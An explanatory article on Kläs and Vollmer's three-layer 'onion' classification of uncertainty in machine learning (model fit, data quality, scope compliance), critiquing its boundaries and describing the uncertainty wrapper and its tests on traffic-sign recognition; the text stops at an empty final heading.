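# Kläs and Vollmer's classification of uncertainty sources in machine learning applications

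## Why a model's test error rate is not enough

Kläs and Vollmer's classification of uncertainty sources sorts the reasons why a machine learning model's output may be wrong. Michael Kläs and Anna Maria Vollmer, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern, Germany, proposed it in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning Applications* (2018). They drew it as an onion with three layers: model fit, data quality and scope compliance. It is intended for engineers who want to put a learned model into something that can hurt people, such as a car or a medical device, and need to know how far to trust each output.

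Kläs and Vollmer's eight-page paper appeared in a Springer proceedings volume. The German Ministry of Education and Research funded part of the work through CrESt, a project on collaborative embedded systems. The paper was presented at WAISE, the first International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering, held in Västerås, Sweden, on 18 September 2018, the day before the main SAFECOMP conference on computer safety. SAFECOMP's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018) lists it first in a session on uncertainty in automated driving. The workshops invited work in progress and potentially controversial topics, but each paper had at least three reviewers. Kläs and Vollmer call theirs a position paper. It contains an argument and a running example but no experiments, and they left case studies for later.

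### The safety problem

A data-driven model is one whose behaviour an algorithm has learned from data. In ordinary software, developers write down what the program should do. Kläs (2018) explains in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* that they can do this only in part for a data-driven component. The model's internal structure also rarely follows human intuition, so a reviewer has trouble tracing how an input leads to an output.

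This fits poorly with existing industry safety standards. IEC 61508 covers safety-related electronic systems in general and ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, but neither was written with machine learning in mind. *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018) independently made the same observation about ISO 26262. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. A traffic sign recogniser has no full specification to prove anything against, because nobody can write down in logic which arrays of pixels show a stop sign. The standards also require safety reviews, and Kläs and Vollmer considered it an open question how anyone could usefully review a deep convolutional network, then the leading type of model for image recognition.

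Nobody can guarantee that such a model is correct, so one reasonable response is to keep it out of safety-critical functions. A sign recogniser could still inform a human driver, but a car could not rely on it to cross an intersection by itself, because the recogniser might miss a stop sign.

Kläs and Vollmer prefer another approach, which others had already begun to discuss. Engineers enclose the model in a larger system that manages the risk using deterministic rules that can be verified. For every image, the model gives the larger system its answer and an estimate of how likely that answer is to be wrong. The larger system weighs this likelihood against the consequences of acting on a mistake. Suppose the model finds no stop sign at the intersection but reports high uncertainty. The car can check its GPS position as a second source of information, or slow down so that it has time to analyse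 more images.

The proposal requires evidence that the model's uncertainty estimates are right. Even if engineers verify the rules of the containing system perfectly, those rules will lead to bad decisions if the model attaches an uncertainty of 0.1% to answers that are wrong one time in ten. Kläs and Vollmer therefore require uncertainty information that "can justifiably be trusted", a phrase they adapt from an established definition of dependable systems. A year later, in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019), Kläs and a colleague proposed a separate component, the uncertainty wrapper, to provide this information.

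### What an error rate of 0.54% leaves out

Developers already publish a model's error rate on a test set. Kläs and Vollmer take their example from *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* by Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), who averaged the predictions of 25 neural networks. The averaged predictions were wrong for 68 images in the test set of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, an error rate of 0.54%, or an accuracy of 99.46%. Human test subjects made about twice as many errors. Kläs and Vollmer call the accuracy excellent, but point out that a car that ignores one stop sign in two hundred might not be safe enough.

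Their gloss is a little loose, because the benchmark's error rate is calculated per image and a driver cares about signs. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) explain that they kept 30 images of each physical sign, taken as the car drove past, so the 12,630 test images show only 421 signs. Overexposure had washed out most of the yellow centre in half the images of one right-of-way sign, which accounts for more than 15% of all the errors. A car that slowed down and took more images might well have classified that sign correctly. Accuracy also varies by type of sign, from 99.93% for one group of prohibitory signs to 99.07% for the triangular danger signs, so the error rate for danger signs is about thirteen times as high.

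The errors are unevenly distributed across the images. When Cireşan and colleagues set aside the 1% of images on which the networks had the lowest confidence score, the error rate on the rest dropped from 0.54% to 0.24%. That 1% works out to about 126 images containing about 38 of the 68 errors, an error rate of roughly 30%. The published 0.54% therefore understates the chance of error for an image in this group by a factor of more than fifty, and overstates it for the remaining 99% of images by a factor of about two.

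The general point takes one line of algebra. If *p(c)* is the share of test images taken under condition *c*, and *e(c)* is the error rate under that condition, then

average error rate = Σ *p(c)* × *e(c)*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the test images show fog and that the model gets 20% of these wrong. If its error rate on all the other images is 0.34%, the average is still only 0.54%, and an engineer who sees only the average cannot work out the 20%. If the test set contained no fog, the average would be the same however badly the model handled fog. This second case is more worrying, and it is close to the actual situation for some conditions. Stallkamp and colleagues built the benchmark from about ten hours of video, all recorded on daytime drives in March, October and November 2010, so the 0.54% includes no night driving.

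Bad conditions can greatly reduce accuracy. *CURE-TSR* (2017) tested several simpler sign recognition methods on deliberately degraded images. Severe lens blur cut the accuracy of every method by at least 27%, while deepening shadow reduced it only slightly. A better model does not remove the difficulty. A later network has 99.71% accuracy in GTSRB's *Results*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, but this is also an average over the same daytime images.

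The containing system needs an estimate of prediction uncertainty for the image in front of it. Kläs and Vollmer define prediction uncertainty as the likelihood that a model's output is wrong or outside a given range of accuracy. "Wrong" suits outputs that are categories, such as types of sign. For numerical outputs, such as the estimated distance to the car ahead, an engineer must first decide how many metres off counts as a failure. In probability notation, a test error rate estimates P(wrong) for the test set as a whole, but the system at the intersection needs P(wrong | the present situation).

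### Earlier classifications of uncertainty

To estimate that likelihood, an engineer has to know what increases it. Many lists of such factors existed in 2018, and the best-known scheme divides uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the thing being modelled, which more data of the same kind cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty is the modeller's ignorance, which more data can reduce.

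Kläs and Vollmer dismiss the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a parenthesis, as an example of a scheme without sharp boundaries. They give no argument, but others have since given several. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even for a coin toss, the usual example of pure chance, someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. Uncertainty that looked aleatoric would then have become epistemic, so the label depends on the analyst's choice of model. Similarly, for classifiers, *JUCAL* (2026) notes that practitioners can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty by measuring additional features. When fog hides a sign from a car's only camera, the uncertainty is aleatoric relative to that camera's images, but a map that marks the positions of signs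 would remove much of it. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats the boundary as a decision about where to stop refining the analysis.

The mathematics has the same trouble. A popular formula splits the total uncertainty of a prediction as follows:

H[p(z)] = E[H[p(z | θ)]] + information gain about θ.

Here *z* is the unknown answer, θ stands for the model's parameters, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Researchers call the first term on the right aleatoric and the second epistemic. Suppose only two parameter settings remain plausible, and they are equally likely. One assigns a probability of 1 to the sign meaning "stop", and the other assigns a probability of 1 to "yield". Each has an entropy of zero, so the aleatoric term is zero. Their average is an even split with an entropy of one bit, the maximum for two possible answers,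 and all of it counts as epistemic. Yet *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply these terms to language model agents, describes a rival definition under which epistemic uncertainty falls as the set of plausible models shrinks. By that definition, this example has almost no epistemic uncertainty, because only two models are left.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the confusion to researchers having only two names for more than two quantities. It also shows that the terms of the popular formula can be poor estimates of what people take them to measure, which is how much uncertainty would remain or disappear with unlimited data. Both points support the 2018 complaint. The distinction is still useful to a developer deciding whether to collect more data, who has good reason to ask which part of the uncertainty would shrink. But the car at the intersection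 cannot collect more training data, and it needs an estimate of how likely its current answer is to be wrong, whatever the cause.

Other schemes have more categories. Mahdavi-Hezavehi and colleagues reviewed studies of uncertainty in software architecture and grouped its sources under the system's models, its goals and its environment. The statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan, writing in 2001 about computer simulations, distinguished six kinds:

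- parameter uncertainty, about the right values for the model's fixed quantities
- parametric uncertainty, from inputs that vary in use
- structural uncertainty, from the simplifications in the model itself
- algorithmic uncertainty, from numerical approximation
- experimental uncertainty, from errors of measurement
- interpolation uncertainty, about cases between those that someone has actually simulated

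José Faria's 2017 scheme is the closest in subject, since it deals with machine learning in safety-critical applications. It locates the causes of varying output at five levels: experience, task, algorithm, implementation and hardware.

Kläs and Vollmer grant that such lists help people understand uncertainty and spot sources they might have overlooked. But they find the lists hard to use for quantifying prediction uncertainty, for three reasons. Some schemes have blurred boundaries between categories, such as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Some have categories that nobody can reasonably measure and tell apart in a practical machine learning project, such as Kennedy and O'Hagan's six categories. Others have no direct link to the work of building and testing a model.

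The second reason is persuasive. A developer with a trained network and a set of labelled photographs can count errors, but has no obvious way to divide them between categories such as structural and interpolation uncertainty. Kläs and Vollmer give no example for the third reason, and it is unclear whether it applies to Faria, whose levels of algorithm and implementation look like things a developer works on directly. They state the whole objection in a single sentence and did not test any of the rival schemes on data. Still, their three reasons commit them to a replacement that has sharp boundaries and measurable categories and connects to what developers do.

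### From the intended scope to the deployed model

Kläs and Vollmer met the last of these demands by starting from the development process. They observe that most projects roughly follow CRISP-DM, a data mining process model that runs from understanding the domain and the data, through data preparation, modelling and evaluation, to deployment. They go through the process using German traffic signs as an example.

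The developers first define the system's scope as recognising traffic signs in all possible driving conditions of a passenger car on public roads in Germany. They then gather raw data within that scope, perhaps by sending out pilot cars with cameras for several months or by using an existing collection such as the German benchmark, which has more than 50,000 images. They clean the data by filtering out images that are very dark, blurred, strongly backlit or spoiled by lens flare, and they process the rest, for instance by normalising the contrast. They split the cleaned data into modelling data, which they use to build and cross-validate the model, and test data, which they keep back to measure how well it performs on new images. If the result is good enough, they deploy the model, for example in a driver assistance system, with a stated error rate of 0.54%.

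Each step makes the data a narrower sample of the world, as the first step in building the real benchmark shows. Stallkamp and colleagues began with 144,769 labelled images in 70 sign classes. They discarded every sign with fewer than 30 images and every class left with fewer than nine signs, which reduced the set to 51,840 images in 43 classes. Their reasons were sound, but a car on German roads will meet signs from the 27 missing classes, and a model trained on the benchmark cannot classify them correctly.

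Kläs and Vollmer derive their three layers from this sequence. The first is model fit, because the model only approximates the patterns in the cleaned data. The second is data quality, because in use the model receives images that nobody has cleaned. The third is scope compliance, because the car may drive into situations that the raw data never covered. The 0.54% error rate was supposed to measure model fit alone, on clean data. But the makers of the benchmark had left blurred, reflective and overexposed images in the test set, so poor image quality caused some of the 68 errors.

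## Model fit, data quality and scope compliance

In the onion model, model fit is the core, data quality is the middle layer and scope compliance is the outer layer. Each layer adds uncertainty that testing the layers inside it does not reveal.

### Model fit

Model-fit uncertainty arises because a learned model only approximates the real relationship between input and output. According to Kläs and Vollmer, the number of model parameters, the choice of input variables and the amount of training data can limit the approximation. Developers measure this uncertainty by counting errors on test data taken from the cleaned dataset.

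A test sample gives only an estimate of the true error, so Kläs recommends statistical tools such as confidence intervals. For 68 errors in 12,630 images, a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4% to 0.7%. That calculation treats the images as independent, but the benchmark has 30 images of each sign, so the real interval is wider.

Kläs also divides a model's error on new data into bias, variance and irreducible error. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, write this decomposition for numerical predictions as

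expected squared error = Var(*Y* | *x*) + Var(*ŷ* | *x*) + bias(*ŷ* | *x*)².

Here *x* is the input, *Y* is the true answer and *ŷ* is the model's prediction. The first term is the irreducible error, which exists because inputs that look identical can have different true answers. The second is the variance, or how much the prediction would change with a different training set. Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the average true answer. More training data reduces variance. A more complex model reduces bias but usually has higher variance, so Kläs describes developers as looking for a good balance between the two. This approach fits very large neural networks less well. Gruber and colleagues point out that these networks can have more parameters than training examples, and that their error can reach a second low point when they do.

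Gruber and colleagues identify the first term with aleatoric uncertainty and the other two with epistemic uncertainty. The model-fit layer therefore contains both kinds, so the layers of the onion model do not correspond to the older distinction. Keeping the three terms together is practical because developers can estimate the total error from test data. They generally cannot calculate the terms separately, because they do not know the true average answer for each input.

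The measurement assumes that the test data represent the setting in which the model will run and that live inputs are as good as the cleaned data. Both assumptions hold for test images that developers draw at random from a cleaned dataset, but either can fail on the road. Kläs and Vollmer therefore treat the measured error as an approximate lower bound on the uncertainty that remains in use. The bound applies to average uncertainty, so the uncertainty for individual images can be well below it, as it was for the best-recognised prohibitory signs in the German benchmark. Even the average could fall below the bound on a route with mostly easy signs.

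### Data quality

Data-quality uncertainty is the additional uncertainty when the current input is of lower quality than the cleaned data. A low-resolution camera, a damaged lens, rain, fog or difficult light can all cause it.

Gruber and colleagues derive a formula for errors in a model's inputs that describes part of this effect. Let *Z* be a clear view of the scene and *X* the degraded image of it. If the degraded image contains no information about the answer that the clear view lacks, then

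Var(*Y* | *X* = *x*) = E[Var(*Y* | *Z*) | *x*] + Var(E[*Y* | *Z*] | *x*).

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain with a clear view, averaged over all the scenes that could have produced the image *x*. The second term comes from not knowing which of those scenes the camera was facing. Suppose *Y* is 1 for a stop sign and 0 for anything else, and a clear view always shows which it is, so the first term is zero. If 90% of the scenes that could have produced a foggy image contain a stop sign, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, all of it from the second term, and even the best possible classifier would be wrong about one such image in ten.

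A real model may do worse. If the developers filtered foggy images out of the training data, the model has never learned what signs look like in fog. More training images could correct that but not restore the information that the fog removed.

Developers have to extend their usual tests to find out how much each data quality problem reduces accuracy. They also have to measure data quality when they prepare the dataset and again after deployment, so that the system can adjust its uncertainty for each image it receives. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) suggest in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates for AI* that a rain sensor, or a second neural network that detects rain, could take the measurement after deployment.

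According to Kläs, a model may be a poor source of information about the quality of its input. Low resolution makes errors more likely, but knowing that an image has low resolution does not help a model decide which sign it shows, so training tends to discard that information. He also found existing data quality standards, such as ISO/IEC 25012, of limited help because they take the viewpoint of a human decision maker, and most quality models deal with structured data instead of images. Images with the worst defects are often rare in a representative sample, so he suggests generating artificial ones, for example by adding weather effects to existing photographs. For structured inputs from sensors with known errors, developers can draw many plausible true values, run the model on each and look at the spread of the outputs, though this takes a lot of computing time.

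Later papers call this layer "input quality". Kläs and Sembach (2019) still wrote "data quality", but *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, an undated poster by Kläs and Jöckel that cites work from 2020, uses the new name. Gerber and colleagues use it too, along with the name "onion shell model". Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page advertising the institute's services, has the old term. None of these works gives a reason for the change, but "data quality" could easily mean the quality of the dataset instead of the live input. The new name avoids confusing the two, and *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) treats the quality of the test data as a separate limitation.

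### Scope compliance

Kläs and Vollmer define scope-compliance uncertainty as the likelihood that the model is operating outside the scope for which its developers tested it. Model fit and data quality instead concern the chance of a wrong answer. A model outside its scope may still be right, but its test results no longer give any reason to expect this.

Kläs describes a scope as a statistical population with limits in time, space and subject matter. His example is every valid traffic sign in Germany, as seen from passenger cars in 2016. Compliance can fail in two ways.

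A car may leave the intended scope, for instance by crossing into a country that does not follow the Vienna Convention, the treaty that standardises road signs. The system can detect this by comparing its GPS position, speed, temperature, date and time with the limits the developers set. For limits nobody anticipated, Kläs suggests novelty detection, which looks for inputs unlike those in the original data.

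The dataset may also fail to represent the intended scope. If the pilot cars collected images only between May and October, the test data probably contain no snow-covered signs. A GPS check cannot reveal this gap, because a car in Bavaria in January is still within the intended scope. Developers have to record the place, date and weather for each image and compare their distribution with the one they expect in use. Kläs recommends methods such as random or stratified sampling to obtain representative data.

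The definition in Kläs's white paper fits this second failure badly. It defines scope compliance as the likelihood that the model is within its *intended* scope, whereas the paper with Vollmer refers to the scope for which developers *tested* the model. The car in Bavaria is fully within the intended scope, so the missing winter images are a scope compliance problem only under the definition based on testing.

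In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of small neural networks that sort blood cells into types. They did not build a scope compliance check because all their samples came from the intended scope. The samples came from 100 healthy donors, but doctors use the proportions of these cells to diagnose immune disorders. If the intended scope included patients with such disorders, the dataset would not represent it.

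Kläs adds concept drift to this layer, meaning a change over time in the relationship between input and correct output. For example, Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. Test data always come from the past, so drift is unavoidable in the long run unless the relationship rests on stable physical laws. Developers can try to detect drift, or adapt to it by retraining the model or combining models from different periods.

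Some later work measures scope compliance statistically. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) builds on SafeML, a method that compares the distribution of the training data with that of a batch of live inputs. If the distance is too large, the system can call in a human operator. The method needs a batch, so it cannot be used on a single image. Because it compares only inputs, it can also miss some concept drift, such as a sign that changes its meaning but not its appearance. Gruber and colleagues report unstable labels in a task where experts assigned occupation codes to people's descriptions of their jobs. Experts from different institutes agreed on 57% of the codes, while those within one institute agreed on about 71% or 84%, depending on the institute. A model trained on one institute's codes would not transfer to another, even if the job descriptions were identical.

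### How sharp the boundaries are

Kläs and Vollmer claim to provide "three clearly separated and measurable constructs". Direct published criticism of this claim is hard to find, so the objections below come from applying Kläs and Vollmer's definitions to their own examples and to later work from their institute.

The separation is clearest on the poster by Kläs and Jöckel, which shows three cases for a component that has detected a 50 km/h speed limit. In Mannheim with no rain, its uncertainty is below 0.2%. With 7 mm of rain per hour there, the upper limit rises to 1.7%. With coordinates in New York and no rain, it is 100%, because the car has left the target application scope. Rain is a data quality factor and position is a scope factor, and a different sensor measures each.

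Weather and light are harder to place. Kläs and Vollmer assign fog to data quality, but they assign snow-covered signs to scope compliance if the data come from May to October. Both fog and snow can hide a sign from the camera, but their classification depends on what data the developers collected. If the pilot cars had also driven in January, the raw data would have contained snow-covered signs. Snow would then have been a data quality problem if the developers had filtered those images out, while the resulting errors would have counted towards model fit if they had kept them. The same image can therefore belong to any of the three layers. Darkness is also hard to place, since Kläs and Vollmer list very dark images among those that developers might filter out, but list the time of day among the characteristics for checking scope.

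Filtering the test data also changes how the same model's errors are divided between model-fit and data-quality uncertainty. Suppose a test set has 9,500 clear images and 500 blurred ones, and the model misclassifies 0.4% of the clear images and 10% of the blurred ones. If the team removes the blurred images, model-fit uncertainty is 0.4%, and blur adds 9.6 percentage points of data-quality uncertainty. If the team keeps them, the 88 errors give a model-fit uncertainty of 0.88%, and blur adds only 9.12 points. Data-quality uncertainty for a clear image is then minus 0.48 points, which makes little sense because this layer is supposed to add to a lower bound.

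Later studies from Fraunhofer IESE contain similar overlaps:

- Gerber and colleagues treat a pedestrian's distance from the car as a quality factor, but limit the scope to 25 metres. A pedestrian at 24 metres raises data-quality uncertainty and one at 26 metres is out of scope, though the two images hardly differ.
- Jöckel and colleagues use the measured brightness of markers on blood cells as a quality factor and suggest the usual range of the same measurements as a test of scope. They also include the model's own answer among the quality factors, because its error rate may differ between positive and negative answers. That is a difference in model fit.
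- Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning*, a blog post, describes building a scope compliance estimate from artificially corrupted images. Corrupted images are a standard way to test the effect of poor data quality.

The best reply is that the layers are meant to tell engineers what to do, so they do not have to be natural kinds. Kläs and Vollmer justify the distinction by arguing that each type of uncertainty requires different measures. When model-fit uncertainty is high, engineers need a better model or more training data. For data quality, they need tests on degraded inputs and sensors that detect the degradation. For scope compliance, they need to monitor where the system is operating and collect data that represent its intended use. The filtering example partly supports this reply. However the team divides the uncertainty, the total is 0.4% for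 a clear image and 10% for a blurred one, provided that somebody tests the blurred images.

This reply supports only a weaker claim than the original. Once a team has fixed its scope, dataset and filtering rules, it can assign most inputs to a layer. The boundaries are clear within that project but not across projects, and a supplier can report a lower model-fit uncertainty by filtering more strictly. Anyone comparing two models needs to see the filtering rules as well as the error rates.

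The claim that the layers can be measured holds better for some layers than for others. Developers can measure model fit on any labelled test set, but they can measure only the data quality problems they have thought of and can detect. To check whether a dataset represents its scope, they have to compare it with a distribution they have partly assumed.

### Comparison with other classifications

Three other classifications, none of which cites Kläs and Vollmer, cover much of the same ground. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, list seven factors that affect how reliably a car perceives its surroundings. Their position paper appeared in the same proceedings volume as Kläs and Vollmer's, so the missing citation is no surprise. Gruber and colleagues approach the subject as statisticians. Bilson, Cox and colleagues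 (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, come from metrology, the science of measurement, and list five sources. Their categories correspond only roughly to the three layers:

| Layer | Czarnecki and Salay | Gruber and colleagues | Bilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fit | Model uncertainty | Irreducible error, estimation error, wrong type of model | Ambiguous classes, choice of model, model parameters |
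| Data quality | Difficult situations, sensor properties | Errors in the inputs | Measurement errors in new inputs |
| Scope compliance | Gaps in the development data, unfamiliar operating conditions | Differences between training and deployment | No separate category |
| No layer of its own | Unclear concepts, labelling errors | Labelling errors | Errors in the training data |

The most important omission from the onion, shown in the last row, is uncertainty about the concept that the system has to recognise, which is where Czarnecki and Salay begin. They define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider, but people could still disagree about whether somebody pushing a bicycle counts. Such disagreements affect which scenes the developers collect and how people label them. Kläs and Vollmer define uncertainty as the likelihood of a wrong output, so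 they assume that a right answer exists and that the test data contain it.

Czarnecki and Salay also trace how one factor influences another. In their scheme, the missing winter images are a gap in the development data that makes the model less certain, and the gap matters when the car encounters snow in operation. Kläs and Vollmer put the whole sequence under scope compliance. Their version is simpler, but it does not show that adding winter images would improve the model as well as the test. The factors in Czarnecki and Salay's longer list are not sharply separated either. The list places a misaligned sensor under unfamiliar operating conditions, although it has a separate factor for sensor properties that includes calibration and placement.

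Gruber and colleagues argue that a simple division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty "does not do justice" to the many sources of uncertainty. This supports Kläs and Vollmer's decision to look for another scheme, and data quality and scope compliance both have counterparts in Gruber and colleagues' account. But part of the argument counts against the onion model. Gruber and colleagues show that even in simple linear regression, the width of a prediction interval is not the sum of an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. In the onion model, each layer contributes "additional" uncertainty, which could lead developers to add the layers up in the same way. That would be a mistake because the effect of fog on the images, for example, depends on the model. A network trained on foggy images will lose less accuracy than one that was not, so developers cannot measure the accuracy lost to poor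 data quality once and apply that figure to every model.

Their account of deployment is also more precise than Kläs and Vollmer's about what happens when a model is used outside its scope. They imagine a photographer who trains a model on animal pictures from Europe, including elephants and giraffes in zoos, and uses it on safari. The mix of animals changes, but an elephant still looks like an elephant, so with enough training data the model could still work. It would fail on zebras if the training pictures contained none. Kläs and Vollmer would count the whole safari as use outside the tested scope, which is cautious but doesn't help the photographer work out which answers to distrust.

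Kläs and Vollmer doubted that finer categories could be measured, and Bilson and colleagues provide some evidence on this. To classify land cover from satellite data, they used a statistical model that explicitly represents four of their five sources of uncertainty by assuming that the inputs in each class follow a bell-shaped distribution. When they used a neural network to detect an irregular heartbeat, they left out uncertainty about the choice of model and did not model input errors explicitly, because the available methods required too much computation. This evidence supports Kläs and Vollmer's doubt more for neural networks, their main concern, than for simpler statistical models.

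## Estimating the uncertainty of a single output

The three layers explain why an output may be wrong, but the car at the intersection also needs an estimate of how uncertain that output is. Kläs and Sembach proposed the uncertainty wrapper in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*. It surrounds an existing model and adds such an estimate to each output.

The wrapper treats the model as a black box, so engineers can add it without changing or retraining the model. Many models give a confidence score with each answer, but Jöckel and colleagues warn that most of these scores are not real probabilities. The scores also tend to be too optimistic because they derive from the training data. As a separate component, the wrapper can also use other information, such as signals from a rain sensor or a GPS receiver.

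### The four parts of the wrapper

*Handling Uncertainty in Collaborative Embedded Systems Engineering* (2021), a book chapter that Jöckel and Kläs wrote with four colleagues, describes these parts:

- The scope model turns raw signals into facts about the scope, such as whether the GPS position is in Germany.
- The scope compliance model uses those facts to calculate the probability that the car is outside the target application scope.
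- The quality model measures conditions that could make the image harder to recognise, such as the amount of rain.
- The quality impact model converts those measurements into an error rate.

The scope compliance model can be a simple check of fixed limits, which gives a probability of either 0 or 1. It can also measure how similar the live data are to the development data.

The quality impact model is a decision tree, a branching series of questions such as whether more than 3 mm of rain is falling per hour. Each path ends in a leaf, which represents a group of situations with a similar error rate. To build the tree, engineers run the finished machine learning model on labelled images and record the quality measurements for each image and whether the model's answer was right. An algorithm finds the question that best separates right answers from wrong ones, then repeats the search within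 each resulting group. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, limited each path to at most eight questions. Engineers use a tree partly because an expert on driving or medicine can read the questions and judge whether they make sense.

A leaf's error rate is still an average, like the benchmark's 0.54%, but it covers a much narrower group of images.

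### From error counts to an upper bound

Engineers cannot directly use the error rates from the images used to build the tree. The algorithm selected the tree's questions because they worked well on those images, which was partly luck. The images may also show an unrealistic mix of conditions. In a study of pedestrian detection in a driving simulator, Gerber and colleagues varied the weather evenly in the images they used to build their trees. They then calibrated the trees on images with weather sampled from ten years of real observations.

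For calibration, engineers sort a set of images into the leaves and count the errors in each leaf. The images must be representative of the target application scope, and the engineers must not have used them to build the tree.

A leaf with few images might have few errors by chance. The wrapper therefore reports an upper bound on the leaf's error rate at a chosen confidence level, the probability with which the bound is required to hold. In the standard exact method, the bound is the error rate at which so few errors would be very unlikely. If a leaf has *n* independent images and no errors, and the confidence level is γ, the bound *q* satisfies

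(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 1 − γ.

Groß and colleagues required at least 200 samples in each leaf and a confidence level of 99.9%. By this method, a leaf with 200 samples and no errors has a bound of 3.4%. The lowest bound in their final results was 0.72%, which would require about 960 samples without an error.

The 99.9% confidence level applies to each leaf separately. A tree with eight levels of questions can have up to 256 leaves, so the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 23%. The method also assumes that the samples are independent. Groß and colleagues calibrated on series of ten images, and each series showed one sign under largely the same conditions. 200 samples could therefore come from only 20 series, in which case the real confidence is lower than 99.9%.

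### Combining scope and quality

The wrapper next has to combine the leaf's bound *q*, which applies only within the scope, with the probability *s* that the car is in scope. By the law of total probability,

P(correct) = *s* × P(correct | in scope) + (1 − *s*) × P(correct | out of scope).

The first conditional probability is at least 1 − *q*. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and Sembach make the worst-case assumption that outputs there are never correct. The last term is then zero, and the uncertainty is

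*u* = 1 − *s*(1 − *q*).

The three speed limit cases on the poster by Kläs and Jöckel fit this formula, with an example confidence level of 99.99%.

| Place and weather | *s* | *q* | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, dry | 0 | Makes no difference | 100% |
| Mannheim, dry | 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Mannheim, 7 mm of rain per hour | 1 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The worst-case assumption is reasonable in New York, where speed limits are in miles per hour and the signs look different, but it is far too pessimistic in neighbouring Austria, where many signs look much like German ones and the model would often be right. The car would still receive an uncertainty of 100% in Austria and would have to drive without the sign recogniser.

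Small doubts about scope also increase *u* substantially. If *q* is 0.2% and there is a 1% chance that the car has left the scope, *u* is about 1.2%, six times what it would be without the doubt. *u* is an upper bound at the stated confidence level only if the estimate of *s* is equally trustworthy. A GPS check can probably provide such an estimate for national borders, but getting one is much harder for a limit that nobody anticipated.

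### Three layers but two quantities

The formula has two inputs, although the onion model has three layers. Scope compliance determines *s*, while *q* covers both model fit and data quality. The 1.7% for rain in Mannheim includes mistakes the model would also have made in dry weather. The wrapper's calculation separates only scope compliance from the other two sources, although Gerber and colleagues write that the onion model allows a mathematical separation of all three.

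The difference of 1.5 percentage points between the wet and dry figures can't simply be attributed to rain, because both figures are upper bounds that depend on the amount of calibration data. At a confidence level of 99.99%, a leaf with no errors in about 4,600 images has a bound of 0.2%, and a leaf with no errors in about 540 images has a bound of 1.7%. Rain might therefore have had no effect on the model, and the wet leaf might have a higher bound only because it had fewer images.

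By the same arithmetic, a low bound requires a lot of data. The test set of the German benchmark contains only 421 physical signs. If each sign counts as one independent trial, a model that recognised all of them would still have a bound of 2.2%.

The car needs only the total uncertainty, so merging the two layers does it no harm. Merging is a problem for engineers who want to reduce the uncertainty, because they cannot tell from a high *q* whether to improve the model or clean the camera lens. Kläs and Vollmer justified separating the layers on the grounds that each requires different measures.

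### Tests on traffic signs

Most published tests of the wrapper come from Fraunhofer IESE and date from 2023 or earlier. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes an industry project in which the institute and the engineering company IAV applied the wrapper to an existing component.

The tests mostly use the Brier score. For each output, the evaluator takes the difference between the estimated uncertainty and the result, which is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, then squares it. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. It has three components:

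Brier score = *e*(1 − *e*) − resolution + unreliability.

Here *e* is the model's overall error rate. Resolution measures how well the estimates separate risky cases from safe ones, and unreliability measures how far they are from the observed error rates. Giving every output the same uncertainty, *e*, results in a score of *e*(1 − *e*). A wrapper has to score lower than that to be more useful than a published test error rate.

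Groß and colleagues took 1,307 series of images from the German benchmark and added nine kinds of defects, including rain, darkness, motion blur and dirt on the lens. They based the combinations of defects on historical weather data and real street locations. Their network misclassified 7.89% of the test images. Using that error rate as the uncertainty estimate for every image would have given a Brier score of 0.0726. The ordinary wrapper scored 0.0661, only 9% better. The measured quality factors explained little of the difference between right and wrong answers.

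When the researchers used several images of the same sign, a majority vote among the answers so far reduced the average error rate to 5.57%, and to 3.69% by the tenth image. Groß and colleagues then added four facts about the series to the decision tree, such as the share of earlier answers that agreed with the vote. The extended wrapper had a Brier score of 0.0356, about a third lower than the 0.0526 a constant estimate would have scored for the votes. It gave its lowest uncertainty bound, 0.72%, in 65.9% of cases.

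They also tried multiplying the uncertainties of the individual images. Two images with an uncertainty of 8% each would have a combined uncertainty of 0.64%. But a dirty lens affects both images, so the errors are not independent, and this method was badly overconfident.

### Abrupt jumps between estimates

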